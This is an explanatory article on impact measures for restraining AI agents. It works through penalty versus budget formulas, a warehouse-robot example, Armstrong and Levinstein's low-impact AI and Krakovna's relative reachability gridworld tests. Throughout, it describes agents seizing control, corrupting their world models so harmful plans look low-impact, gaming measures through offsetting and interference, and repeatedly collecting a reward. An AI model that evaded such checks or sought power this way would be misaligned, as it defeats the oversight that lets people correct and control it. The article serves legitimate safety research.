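# Limiting an AI agent's internal goals by estimating their impact on the environment

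## How an impact estimate can limit what an agent pursues

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI agent changes the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise. AI safety researchers proposed such measures to restrain agents. If a plan gets a high number, the agent loses reward for it or may not be allowed to carry it out, so goals that only drastic plans can achieve stop being worth pursuing. The terms "impact regularisation", "side-effect penalties" and "low-impact AI" refer to roughly the same idea.

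In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve something, such as a robot that carries boxes, a trading program, or a language model with access to somebody's email. A plan is a course of action open to the agent. The assigned goal is the task or reward that the designer gives the agent. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by having it try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards the actions that received higher rewards.

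An agent's internal goals, the ones it actually pursues, can differ from the goal it was assigned. The agent may adopt subgoals, which are steps towards some other goal. For example, a robot assigned to move boxes has reason to keep its battery charged and to get doors open. Most subgoals are harmless, but a few, such as seeking power, are not. The entry on *Impact Regularization* in the forum LessWrong's reference pages cites theorems suggesting that seeking power tends to be optimal for strongly goal-directed systems. Control over the building, for instance, would help the robot move the boxes and achieve nearly any other goal. Training may also leave the system with a learned objective, an aim that earned reward during training but differs from what the designer meant.

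Designers can't prevent every bad outcome by forbidding them one at a time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for that, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a real workplace holds far more breakable things than anyone will think to list. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

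A list of forbidden effects also permits whatever it omits, including changes that the agent could not yet make when the designer wrote the list, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact* agents. And someone has to decide which changes are bad and which parts of the world are important, and that decision brings back most of the difficulty of specifying human values.

So the proposal is to penalise change itself. Amodei and colleagues suggested this might work because the present state of an environment often reflects what people want, so an unplanned disturbance will tend to make it worse. Side effects, meaning changes that are not part of the assigned goal, are also similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Victoria Krakovna, who devised one of the best-known impact measures, described the research to the podcast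 AXRP (2021) as a minimalistic form of value alignment, because human values are complicated and a general heuristic such as low impact may be easier to capture.

This claim is about averages and can fail in particular cases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The penalty gives the system an incentive to choose a reaction that produces little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic, over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty would not fix this, because the penalty would still depend on the amount of change rather than how bad the change is.

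### From a penalty to a limit on goals

Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer could use an impact estimate to give the agent either a preference for reaching its goal with few side effects or a limited "budget" of impact. Both approaches require a definition of change. Distance from the initial state is a poor definition, since an agent penalised for that distance would also resist changes caused by natural processes and people's actions. They suggested comparing the future under the agent's plan with the future under a null policy, in which the agent stays passive, though it isn't obvious what passivity means for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The amount of change also depends on how the world is described, since a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

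They also considered penalising influence, the capacity to cause change whether or not the agent uses it. For example, their cleaning robot should leave its water bucket outside when it enters a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it doesn't plan to mop there. They examined an existing measure, empowerment, and found it a bad fit. Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its environment. A button that cuts power to a million houses contributes only one bit, because the agent can either press it or leave it alone. A penalty on empowerment could even reward the robot for smashing a vase now, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

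Suppose, though, that a usable impact estimate exists. The usual way to apply it is to subtract it from the value of a plan:

score(p) = V(p) − λ · I(p)

Here V(p) is the value of plan p under the goal, I(p) is the impact estimate, and λ is a nonnegative weight that the designer sets. The product λ · I(p) is the impact penalty. Lindner and colleagues write the same thing as a reward at each moment of training, equal to the designer's reward minus λ times the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. They find that most proposals in the literature fit this pattern, and that the proposals differ in the baseline and in how they measure the distance.

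The effect on goals follows in two lines. The null action, doing nothing, is what the estimate compares everything else with, so its impact is zero. Let its value be zero too; then its score is zero, and a plan beats it only if V(p) − λ · I(p) is positive. For any plan with some impact this means

V(p) / I(p) > λ

An agent that maximises the score therefore pursues a goal only if at least one plan for that goal gains more than λ per unit of impact. The impact boundary separates goals that have such a plan from goals that don't. If inaction has some value, V(p) becomes the gain over inaction and nothing else changes.

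Suppose an agent has a plan for its task and considers adding a subgoal, such as taking over a machine. The agent prefers the larger plan only if the added value divided by the added impact exceeds the penalty weight λ. The penalty can therefore rule out a dangerous subgoal without changing the assigned goal.

The condition doesn't depend on what a goal is about. A malicious goal that takes only one email may pass at almost any value of λ, while an admirable goal that requires rebuilding a city may fail. The penalty also doesn't delete a goal that fails, so the goal can pass later if λ falls or the agent finds a plan with a lower estimated impact.

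### A warehouse robot

For example, a robot whose assigned goal is to get boxes to a loading bay might have four plans. The numbers are invented, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the formula.

| Plan | Value | Impact | Value per unit of impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Slow route, vase intact | 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 − 0.5λ |
| Fast route, vase broken | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 − 4λ |
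| Seize control of the loading system | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 100 − 30λ |

When λ is zero, the robot seizes control because that plan has the highest value. The slow route, which the designer wants, scores higher once 8 − 0.5λ exceeds 100 − 30λ, which happens when λ is above 92 / 29.5, or about 3.1. The robot then takes the slow route until that route's score reaches zero at λ = 16, above which it does nothing.

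The designer doesn't know those two numbers in advance. Designers commonly start with a λ so high that the agent stays idle, then lower it until the agent does something useful. A designer who starts at 20 and divides by ten would find the robot idle at 20 and in control of the loading system at 2. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning with any fixed step size may jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, add that the designer may misjudge whether a given setting is still safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that the designer does not.

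Smaller steps solve the first problem here, but not in every case. If seizing control is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the slow route beats it only when λ exceeds 992 / 29.5, about 33.6. At that λ the slow route is already worse than doing nothing, so no λ selects it. As the designer lowers λ, the robot stays idle down to about 33.3 and then seizes control, however small the steps. In general, as λ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the one with the most value per unit of impact. That ratio is 16 for the slow route, and for seizing control it is 3.3 in the first version and 33.3 in the second. The range of λ that selects the slow route disappears when seizing control is worth 480, because its ratio is then also 16.

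An impact budget avoids this problem. If the robot must choose the most valuable plan with an impact of 1 or less, it takes the slow route, whether seizing control is worth 100, 1,000 or a million.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same point about deep learning in general. In textbook optimisation, a penalty with the right weight has the same solution as a constraint, and Lindner and colleagues mention this as one way to interpret λ. But the equivalence depends on the problem being convex, which roughly means that returns diminish steadily, and few problems in deep learning are convex. Ramirez and colleagues give the counterexample of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ceiling between 0 and 1. The solution is the point between the endpoints where sin x equals the ceiling. A fixed penalty on sin x always leads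 to an endpoint instead, so the result either exceeds the ceiling or satisfies it far more strictly than necessary. The robot has the same problem. If its plans are plotted as points, with impact on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, a penalty can select only plans that touch a string stretched tight over the top of the points. When seizing control is worth 1,000, the string runs straight from doing nothing to seizing control, well above the slow route, so no penalty weight can select the slow route.

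They also object on practical grounds that a weight has no meaning by itself, whereas a ceiling has the units of the thing it limits. In one example, a network had to be at least half sparse, and the search for a satisfactory weight took seven full training runs. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

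A budget has some disadvantages compared with a penalty. If the budget is 5, the robot takes the fast route and breaks the vase, because that route's value is 10 and the slow route's is 8. With the values in the table, a penalty does not select the fast route at any λ. A budget also gives the robot no reason to reduce its impact below the limit, so it would double its impact from 0.5 to 1 for a tiny gain in value. The penalty's problem with a plan valued at 1,000 can be addressed by capping value. If no plan can count for more than 20, the slow route wins for every λ between about 0.6 and 16. The cap is a reasonable solution when the designer controls the scale of V, but it helps less with a learned objective, whose scale the designer did not choose.

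Everything so far has assumed that the impact estimates are correct. Suppose the estimated impact of seizing control is 0.9, when the true figure is 30. The budget of 1 allows the plan, and the robot carries it out. The penalty fails too. At λ = 10 the slow route scores 3, so seizing control (at its original value of 100) wins as soon as its estimated impact drops below 9.7. In this example the budget tolerates larger errors than the penalty does, but neither tolerates this one. Such an error need not be accidental. As the *low impact* entry explains, if an accurate measure would block the best plan, an agent with a flawed measure gains by finding a similar plan that happens not to count as impact. More capable agents search more plans, so they find more of these flaws.

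Impact estimates can also be too high. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the distant future completely, so an unrefined measure may give every plan except inaction the same enormous impact. If all three plans in the table had an estimated impact of 30, the robot would seize control when λ is below 3.3 and do nothing when it is above, while a budget would either forbid all three plans or allow all three. In both cases, the robot would not take the slow route, because the estimate no longer distinguishes it from the other two plans.

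### Three places for the limit

A designer can put the same formula in the training reward, in the objective the agent evaluates when it plans, or in a check outside the agent.

An impact penalty in the training reward shapes what the system learns to do, and recent evidence suggests that this can work for specific actions. *RLVP* (2026) reports that penalising destructive actions reduced them by a factor of six compared with training on the outcome alone, a large difference relative to the variation across five random seeds. The trained agents also issued more productive commands than before, so they had not simply become passive. The paper recommends penalising only concrete actions that a program can verify, and pairing each penalty with credit for the compliant alternative. This makes training reliable, but the penalty again covers only the destructive actions that somebody listed. The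 penalty also acts on behaviour during training, and the objective that the system learns from it may differ from the reward.

If the agent plans explicitly, the designer can put the penalty in the objective it uses to compare plans. Naiff and Goel use this form, value minus a constant times the penalty. The warehouse arithmetic applies most directly to this version, because the agent weighs each plan, with all its subgoals, against λ before it acts. The designer must be able to write that objective, which is true of a classical planner and much less so of a system whose objective came from training. The agent also computes the impact from its own model of the world, which Naiff and Goel think gives it an incentive to corrupt the model so that harmful plans appear to have little impact. They consider this incentive stronger than the one to tamper with a reward signal, because a plan that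 evades the limit is useful for goals in the real world.

A check outside the agent makes no assumptions about the agent's goals. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines such a check in insurance terms. A contract designates certain external things: ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, security permissions and production systems. An action counts as side-effect-bearing if it changes any of them compared with the null action, and if the agent cannot freely undo the change on its own within agreed limits of time and cost. Payments, sent emails and code deployments are examples. Internal reasoning carries no price, so the agent may consider any goal, and the limit applies only when it pursues that goal through side-effect-bearing actions.

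Such a check has to keep a running total of impact. Sixty actions with an impact of 0.5 each add up to 30, the impact of seizing control, yet each would pass a limit of 1 per action. The check can also alert people instead of blocking actions. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact estimate as a sign that the designer should give feedback, and the *low impact* entry similarly describes a measure that alerts the operators to all large impacts of a plan in order of size. The estimate must still catch every large impact, but it no longer has to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, because a person does that.

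How tight the limit should be depends on its purpose, and researchers want different things from an impact measure. Some hope it will keep an agent cautious while the agent is still learning what humans value. The penalty would start heavy and lighten as evidence accumulates, so the agent would do tasks like laundry for some time before it ran a company. λ would then reflect uncertainty about the goal. An impact measure could also provide protection during training and testing, when a learned objective may still be far from the intended one, and the finished system might have no penalty at all. Some researchers would be content with clearer concepts, even if nobody ever builds a penalty into a working system.

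The most criticized use is permanent restraint, in which an agent performs one task or answers questions and never acquires much influence over anything else. Critics object that a low-impact agent cannot do anything ambitious and that it will lose out to competitors without an impact penalty. Both objections apply to permanent restraint but hardly at all to a safeguard for the test phase. Naiff and Goel illustrate what an ambitious version of permanent restraint would require with a problem they credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The AI must place two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, which is far beyond present technology, and do nothing else.

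## Low-impact AI: making a dangerous goal safe to hold

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) works out what permanent restraint would require of an AI far more capable than people. It starts with goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering spam from an email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these goals in the ways we expect, but a very powerful one might turn the Earth's resources into paperclips, shut down the internet, or kill the patient along with her cancer cells. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the goal unchanged and limit how different the AI can make the world, rather than listing forbidden effects. If the limit works, the paperclip-making AI will make a few more paperclips and then stop.

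Their objective, U = u − μR, is the penalty formula from the warehouse example, where u is the value of a plan, μ is the penalty weight and R is the impact estimate. They also require u to have an upper limit that the AI can get close to without much difficulty.

### A world with the AI and a world without it

The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the "on" signal travelling along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X that the gas blocks it. The AI estimates from its world model how probable different futures are given X and given ¬X, and R measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because the probability of a future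 given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is.

Turning an AI on can change the world even if it stays idle, because people may notice that it is running and react. The paper therefore suggests putting the AI in a sealed box. The box is meant to stop people from seeing whether the AI is active, so that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions. Most other proposals for boxing an AI are meant to contain its influence.

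### Four ways to measure the difference

An exact comparison of the two worlds is useless. A complete description of a world either includes the running AI or doesn't, so it has probability zero in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure therefore describes the world coarsely, through the answers to millions or billions of varied questions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of answers in world w, then

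R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The list can't include things tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use, though it can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to detect. The AI only estimates the probabilities, so nobody has to take the measurements. The questions don't need careful definitions either. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry something else, and the AI could still compare that. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that a powerful enough AI could take over the world and then set every answer as it liked. The measure is supposed to catch the AI before it gets that far, and they expect a longer list to make evasion harder.

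Taken literally, though, their formula can get weaker as the list grows. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, and each answer is an independent fair coin flip if the AI is off. Any particular list of answers then has a probability of 2^−100. If the AI fixes 50 of the answers and leaves the rest to chance, the most likely lists have a probability of 2^−50, so R is about 10^−15 even though the AI controls half the answers. Comparing the probabilities question by question gives 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the constraint as a box in a space with one dimension per variable, which fits the question-by-question version better, and Naiff and Goel also compare worlds feature by feature. However, the question-by-question version misses changes that appear only in combinations of answers.

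Another measure is based on how much it matters to know that the AI was on. For each of a large set of utility functions, which are ways of scoring the world, it compares the expected score given X with the expected score given ¬X. R is the largest gap for any of the functions, given any selection of other facts. The other facts matter because effects can cancel on average. For example, an AI that would enrich a country if a coin landed heads and ruin it if tails might leave the expected score unchanged, but the gap appears once the result of the toss is among the facts. To choose the utility functions, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking an AI for a set likely to cover everything people may care about, then adding others in case something is missing.

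The next measure is based on how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been turned on. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An ideal reasoner with all the data about the world fifty years from now might always detect that the AI had been on, however careful the AI was. So the reasoner sees only a random sample of the data, and the measure is the fraction it needs before the evidence favours "on" or "off" by a factor of ten. An AI that rebuilt the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. As printed, R equals that fraction, so it is larger when the AI is harder to detect, and subtracting it would reward a conspicuous AI. A designer would have to reverse it, for instance by using one minus the fraction.

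The last measure compares only the shapes of the probability distributions over futures with and without the AI, not what those futures contain. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many possible futures, whereas an unrestrained AI would concentrate it on outcomes that suit its goal. The standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded alternatives, but they admit that an AI might produce a distribution with the same shape in a world it had rebuilt for its goal. They tested none of the four measures in a working system.

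### What a bounded goal guarantees

Suppose that u always lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the plan that the AI chooses and let 0 stand for the null action. The AI could have done nothing, so its chosen plan must score at least as well:

u(p) − μR(p) ≥ u(0) − μR(0)

Rearranging gives

R(p) ≤ R(0) + (u(p) − u(0)) / μ ≤ R(0) + 1/μ

If doing nothing has zero impact, R(p) is at most 1/μ. If μ is 1,000, for example, the AI never chooses a plan whose estimated impact is above 0.001.

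Here too, the ceiling doesn't depend on the content of the goal, so it is the same for exterminating humanity as for making paperclips. If every catastrophe has an estimated impact above 0.001, then μ = 1,000 excludes all of them, and even a dangerous goal could be safe to hold.

An early version of this argument appears in the discussion below *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post in which Armstrong set out several of these measures. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a large impact penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken. Paul Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, the AI won't accept an expected penalty above 1, so it won't deploy the nanotechnology if doing so would reliably incur a larger one.

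The cap on an AI's goal has to be easy to approach, because the AI may still try to become more certain of reaching it. Suppose the AI gets full value for 1,000 paperclips and is already 99.9% sure of having made them. It could build more machinery to keep checking, but the remaining gain is at most 0.001, so with μ at 1,000 it will add at most a millionth of a unit of impact to get it. If the cap were hard to reach, the AI would have much more to gain from drastic measures.

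The bound fails when u has no upper limit, because then (u(p) − u(0)) / μ has no upper limit either. Suppose u is the number of paperclips. The coarse-description measure is a difference between probabilities, so it never exceeds 1 and the penalty never exceeds μ. However large μ is, any plan that makes more than μ paperclips beats doing nothing, even a plan that uses up the planet.

Letting the impact estimate grow without limit instead causes a different problem. Yudkowsky's *low impact* entry describes a proposed penalty that is a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. To avoid this, the size of the possible penalties must not grow faster than their probability shrinks.

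Even with a bounded goal, the guarantee applies to R as the AI calculates it, so an AI can escape the guarantee by corrupting its own model of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein add that R isn't an ordinary utility function, and that agents with other kinds of goals tend to change them if they can.

### Small effects on everything

The bound also assumes that R(0) is small, and the *low impact* entry gives a reason to doubt this. Every event has some effect on every later event. When you twitch your thumb, the moving atoms exert a tiny gravitational pull that eventually reaches the other side of the galaxy. If impact means the number of things affected, every plan has the maximum impact, and the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

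This could happen late. During training, an AI might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would seem to work. A more capable version might then learn that every action affects everything, and the penalty would stop guiding its choices, possibly after the AI had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

Measuring the size of the changes doesn't solve the problem in a chaotic system such as the weather. If the AI will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, a hurricane it causes on purpose adds no further penalty.

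Armstrong and Levinstein reply by comparing probabilities rather than outcomes. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect was large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so the probability of Alice winning was about the same whether the AI was on or off, and the breakfast counts as low impact.

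Christiano gave a mathematical version of this reply. Suppose a hurricane happens if an odd number of a thousand small events occur, and one of the events is a sneeze. The sneeze always changes whether a hurricane happens. But if the AI is only 99% sure about each of the other 999 events, the sneeze changes the AI's probability of a hurricane by 0.98^999, or about two in a billion. The AI has to estimate the probability with the sneeze and without it, then subtract. If it estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, it would report a large impact, because it would know that there would be a hurricane in a different place.

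The entry also raises a worry about this: is it acceptable to release a poison as long as you don't know who will be hurt? The coarse description handles this case if it includes the question of how many people die, because the expected number of deaths rises even though nobody can name the victims. But somebody has to think of including that question.

A large effect that the AI can predict is harder to deal with. The commenter Wedrifid imagined people asking an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI predicts that the correct answer will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might be worse, since the refusal would reveal that the answer matters. The null action then also has a large impact, and the AI may try to cancel the effects of whatever it does.

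Christiano suggested measuring only the world outside the box and only for the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read when the hour is over. The people who read it may still change the world, but the AI has no incentive to minimise that change. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added anything to a short time horizon, a limit on the length of the answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano agreed that he had only formalised the instruction to stay in the box, and he doubted that a more generally useful version was possible. I think Yudkowsky's question is fair, because the safety comes mostly from the time limit and the box.

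### Which changes count

Somebody still has to choose the questions, which brings back the objection in the *low impact* entry that deciding what matters depends on human values. Naiff and Goel illustrate the problem with an AI that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. This measure seems wrong only because people care far more about human lives than about orbits.

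Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to include so many different variables, whether or not people care about each one, that any bid for power would disturb some of them. Naiff and Goel add that a variable can be a useful proxy. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change many things they do care about. Overestimating impact is also acceptable, since it mainly makes the AI less useful. People who disagree about values may still agree about impact. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. If people disagree about impact, the designer can use the highest estimate.

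These replies reduce, but don't eliminate, what the designer has to know about human values. In the entry's example, an AI is tasked with painting all cars pink. People will notice the change, and the AI shouldn't try to prevent that. But if the designer exempts every consequence of the finished task, the exemption also covers the damage done by paint made of self-replicating nanomachines that go on to consume the surroundings. The designer could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. That rule works poorly for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount.

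### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

The same difficulty limits what the AI can do. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI development. In that case, no value of μ would be both safe and useful. So they look for ways to permit a particular impact while penalising the rest.

The simplest approach is to exempt the AI's message from the impact measure. The AI compares worlds in which the same message appears, with a random generator supplying the message if the AI is off. This blocks other routes of influence, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

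A more careful version exempts one result from the low-impact requirement. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the operators announce that the advice was good. The AI must keep its impact low given that announcement, so a world in which it gave good advice has to resemble one in which the random selector got lucky. The AI can therefore make picking the best stock much more likely than the selector's 1 in 1,000 chance, but it can't cause other large changes.

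Their most ambitious example involves an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that can deflect it. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact. So the designers build two AIs. The x-AI's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate, and it considers only worlds in which the y-AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct x-coordinate has little impact. The y-AI does the same with the roles exchanged. Both give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. If each AI has a one in a thousand chance of being off, both are on 99.8% of the time.

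The x-AI's objective gives no weight to worlds where the y-AI is on, but the x-AI doesn't have to believe anything false. It may be almost certain that the y-AI is on. Designers can split a yes-or-no answer between two AIs in a similar way. They choose an unrelated yes-or-no question that AIs can solve and people can't. One AI reports whether the two answers match, and the other reports the answer to the unrelated question. People learn no more from either report alone than from a coin flip, but they can work out the original answer from both.

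The asteroid plan depends on the y-coordinate being unavailable when the y-AI is off. A commenter on Armstrong's original post, *high impact from low impact*, pointed out that people might get the coordinate another way. If the probability of that is q, the correct x-coordinate raises the chance of deflecting the asteroid by q, so its impact on the question "did the asteroid hit?" is q. If giving the correct answer is worth 1 to the x-AI, it does so only when μq is below 1. With μ at 1,000, q must be below one in a thousand. That is hard to satisfy, because people facing an asteroid would probably switch the y-AI back on or calculate the coordinate themselves.

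Another commenter noticed that the x-AI considers only worlds where the asteroid hits, so it gives almost no weight to damage that would appear only afterwards. The commenter's example was an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and recruits only people who won't ask for their money before the impact date. If the laser works and the asteroid misses, the scheme will still be there. This flaw is hard to fix within the example, because a more destructive asteroid leaves less of the future for the x-AI's impact estimate to cover.

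Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the designers need the construction. If they had a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they could ask a safe mathematical system for the coordinates. Without that model, the AI would have to work out the physics itself, and its "correct" coordinate might work through a mechanism nobody intended.

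Armstrong and Levinstein say that the construction fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on. In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong calls it a critical flaw that the x-AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the y-AI is off and does something else if the y-AI is on.

The construction also conflicts with a remedy for a different problem. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each then estimates that its work makes almost no difference, although together they may change a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the other's existence or output. If each AI assumes that the other is off, it counts the full impact of the shared task. But the same assumption lets the two laser AIs deflect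 an asteroid while each estimates a low impact. The remedy therefore works for AIs that duplicate each other's work but fails for AIs whose work has a large effect only in combination, including combinations that no designer planned.

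## The vase on the conveyor belt: penalising lost possibilities

Armstrong and Levinstein's method required someone to choose a long list of questions about the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by how much harder it becomes for the agent to reach other states of the world. By this measure, breaking a vase has a high impact because the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the intact vase.

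A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less, and E is an average over chance events. If y is three steps away and γ is 0.9, the reachability is 0.729. If the agent can never get to y, the reachability is zero. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

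Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s_t with a baseline state s'_t:

d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ over s in S of max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is its size. For each state s, the formula takes the drop in reachability compared with the baseline, counting a rise as zero, and then averages these values over all states. At each step, the agent receives an impact penalty of λ · d.

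Take a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. The agent can walk back and forth between A and B, but the step from B to C takes it down a ledge that it can't climb. With A as the baseline and γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| Current square | Reachability of A | of B | of C | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 3 = 0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 / 3 = 0.63 |

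The penalty for the irreversible step is 19 times as large as the penalty for the reversible one. With γ = 1, the penalty is 0 at B and 2/3 at C.

Earlier work on reversibility measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. That measure, 1 − R(s_t; s'_t), reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases that the agent can break but not repair. Breaking one vase makes two of the room's four states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4.

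Each further broken vase adds much less to the penalty, though. However many such vases there are, breaking k of them incurs a total penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. If an agent's task requires breaking ten vases, breaking an eleventh adds only 1/2,048.

### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

A 2019 revision of the paper compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since then, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI. The stepwise baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

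Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. A real designer would have no such score, so the successes are best cases. A score of 0 means that no λ they tried worked.

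In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the agent knocked it off and scored 0. The starting state included the uneaten sushi, so this baseline penalised letting the person eat it, which would have made every state containing the dish unreachable. Both routes earned the same reward, so even a light penalty determined which one the agent took. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. The other two baselines brought the score close to 1, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

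This behaviour is interference. The penalty effectively gave the agent an internal goal, saving the sushi, that nobody had assigned. According to the notes to Krakovna's AXRP interview, a more capable agent with the same incentive might seek control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and γ = 0.99, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the baseline, but the agent would need a few steps to break a rescued vase, so states with a broken vase are slightly less reachable after the rescue. The resulting penalty is small, but it applies at every remaining step, and the agent has nothing left to earn. Undoing a wanted result in this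 way is called offsetting. It disappeared when γ was 1, because the agent could still break the vase later and so had lost nothing. The stepwise baseline also prevented it, because a safe vase becomes part of the baseline one step after the rescue.

The Box environment tests the measure more than the baseline. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The older reversibility measure failed with all three baselines because it gave both pushes the maximum penalty. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Relative reachability succeeded with all three because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

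| Environment | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Knocks the sushi off the belt | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box | Pushes the box to the right | Pushes the box to the right | Pushes the box to the right |

*Behaviour of agents with a relative reachability penalty at γ = 0.99.*

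The tests also have flaws. The older reversibility measure passed the Sushi test only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was the same whatever the agent did. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the Vase environment, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly. Her fix, which she called a hack, was to have the belt carry the vase out of the agent's reach.

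### Closing the door behind you

The stepwise baseline seems to do better in this comparison, but it handles delayed effects poorly. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then one step later the vase is already falling in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalised when the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by simulating inaction from both the current state and the baseline state, then comparing the two simulated futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

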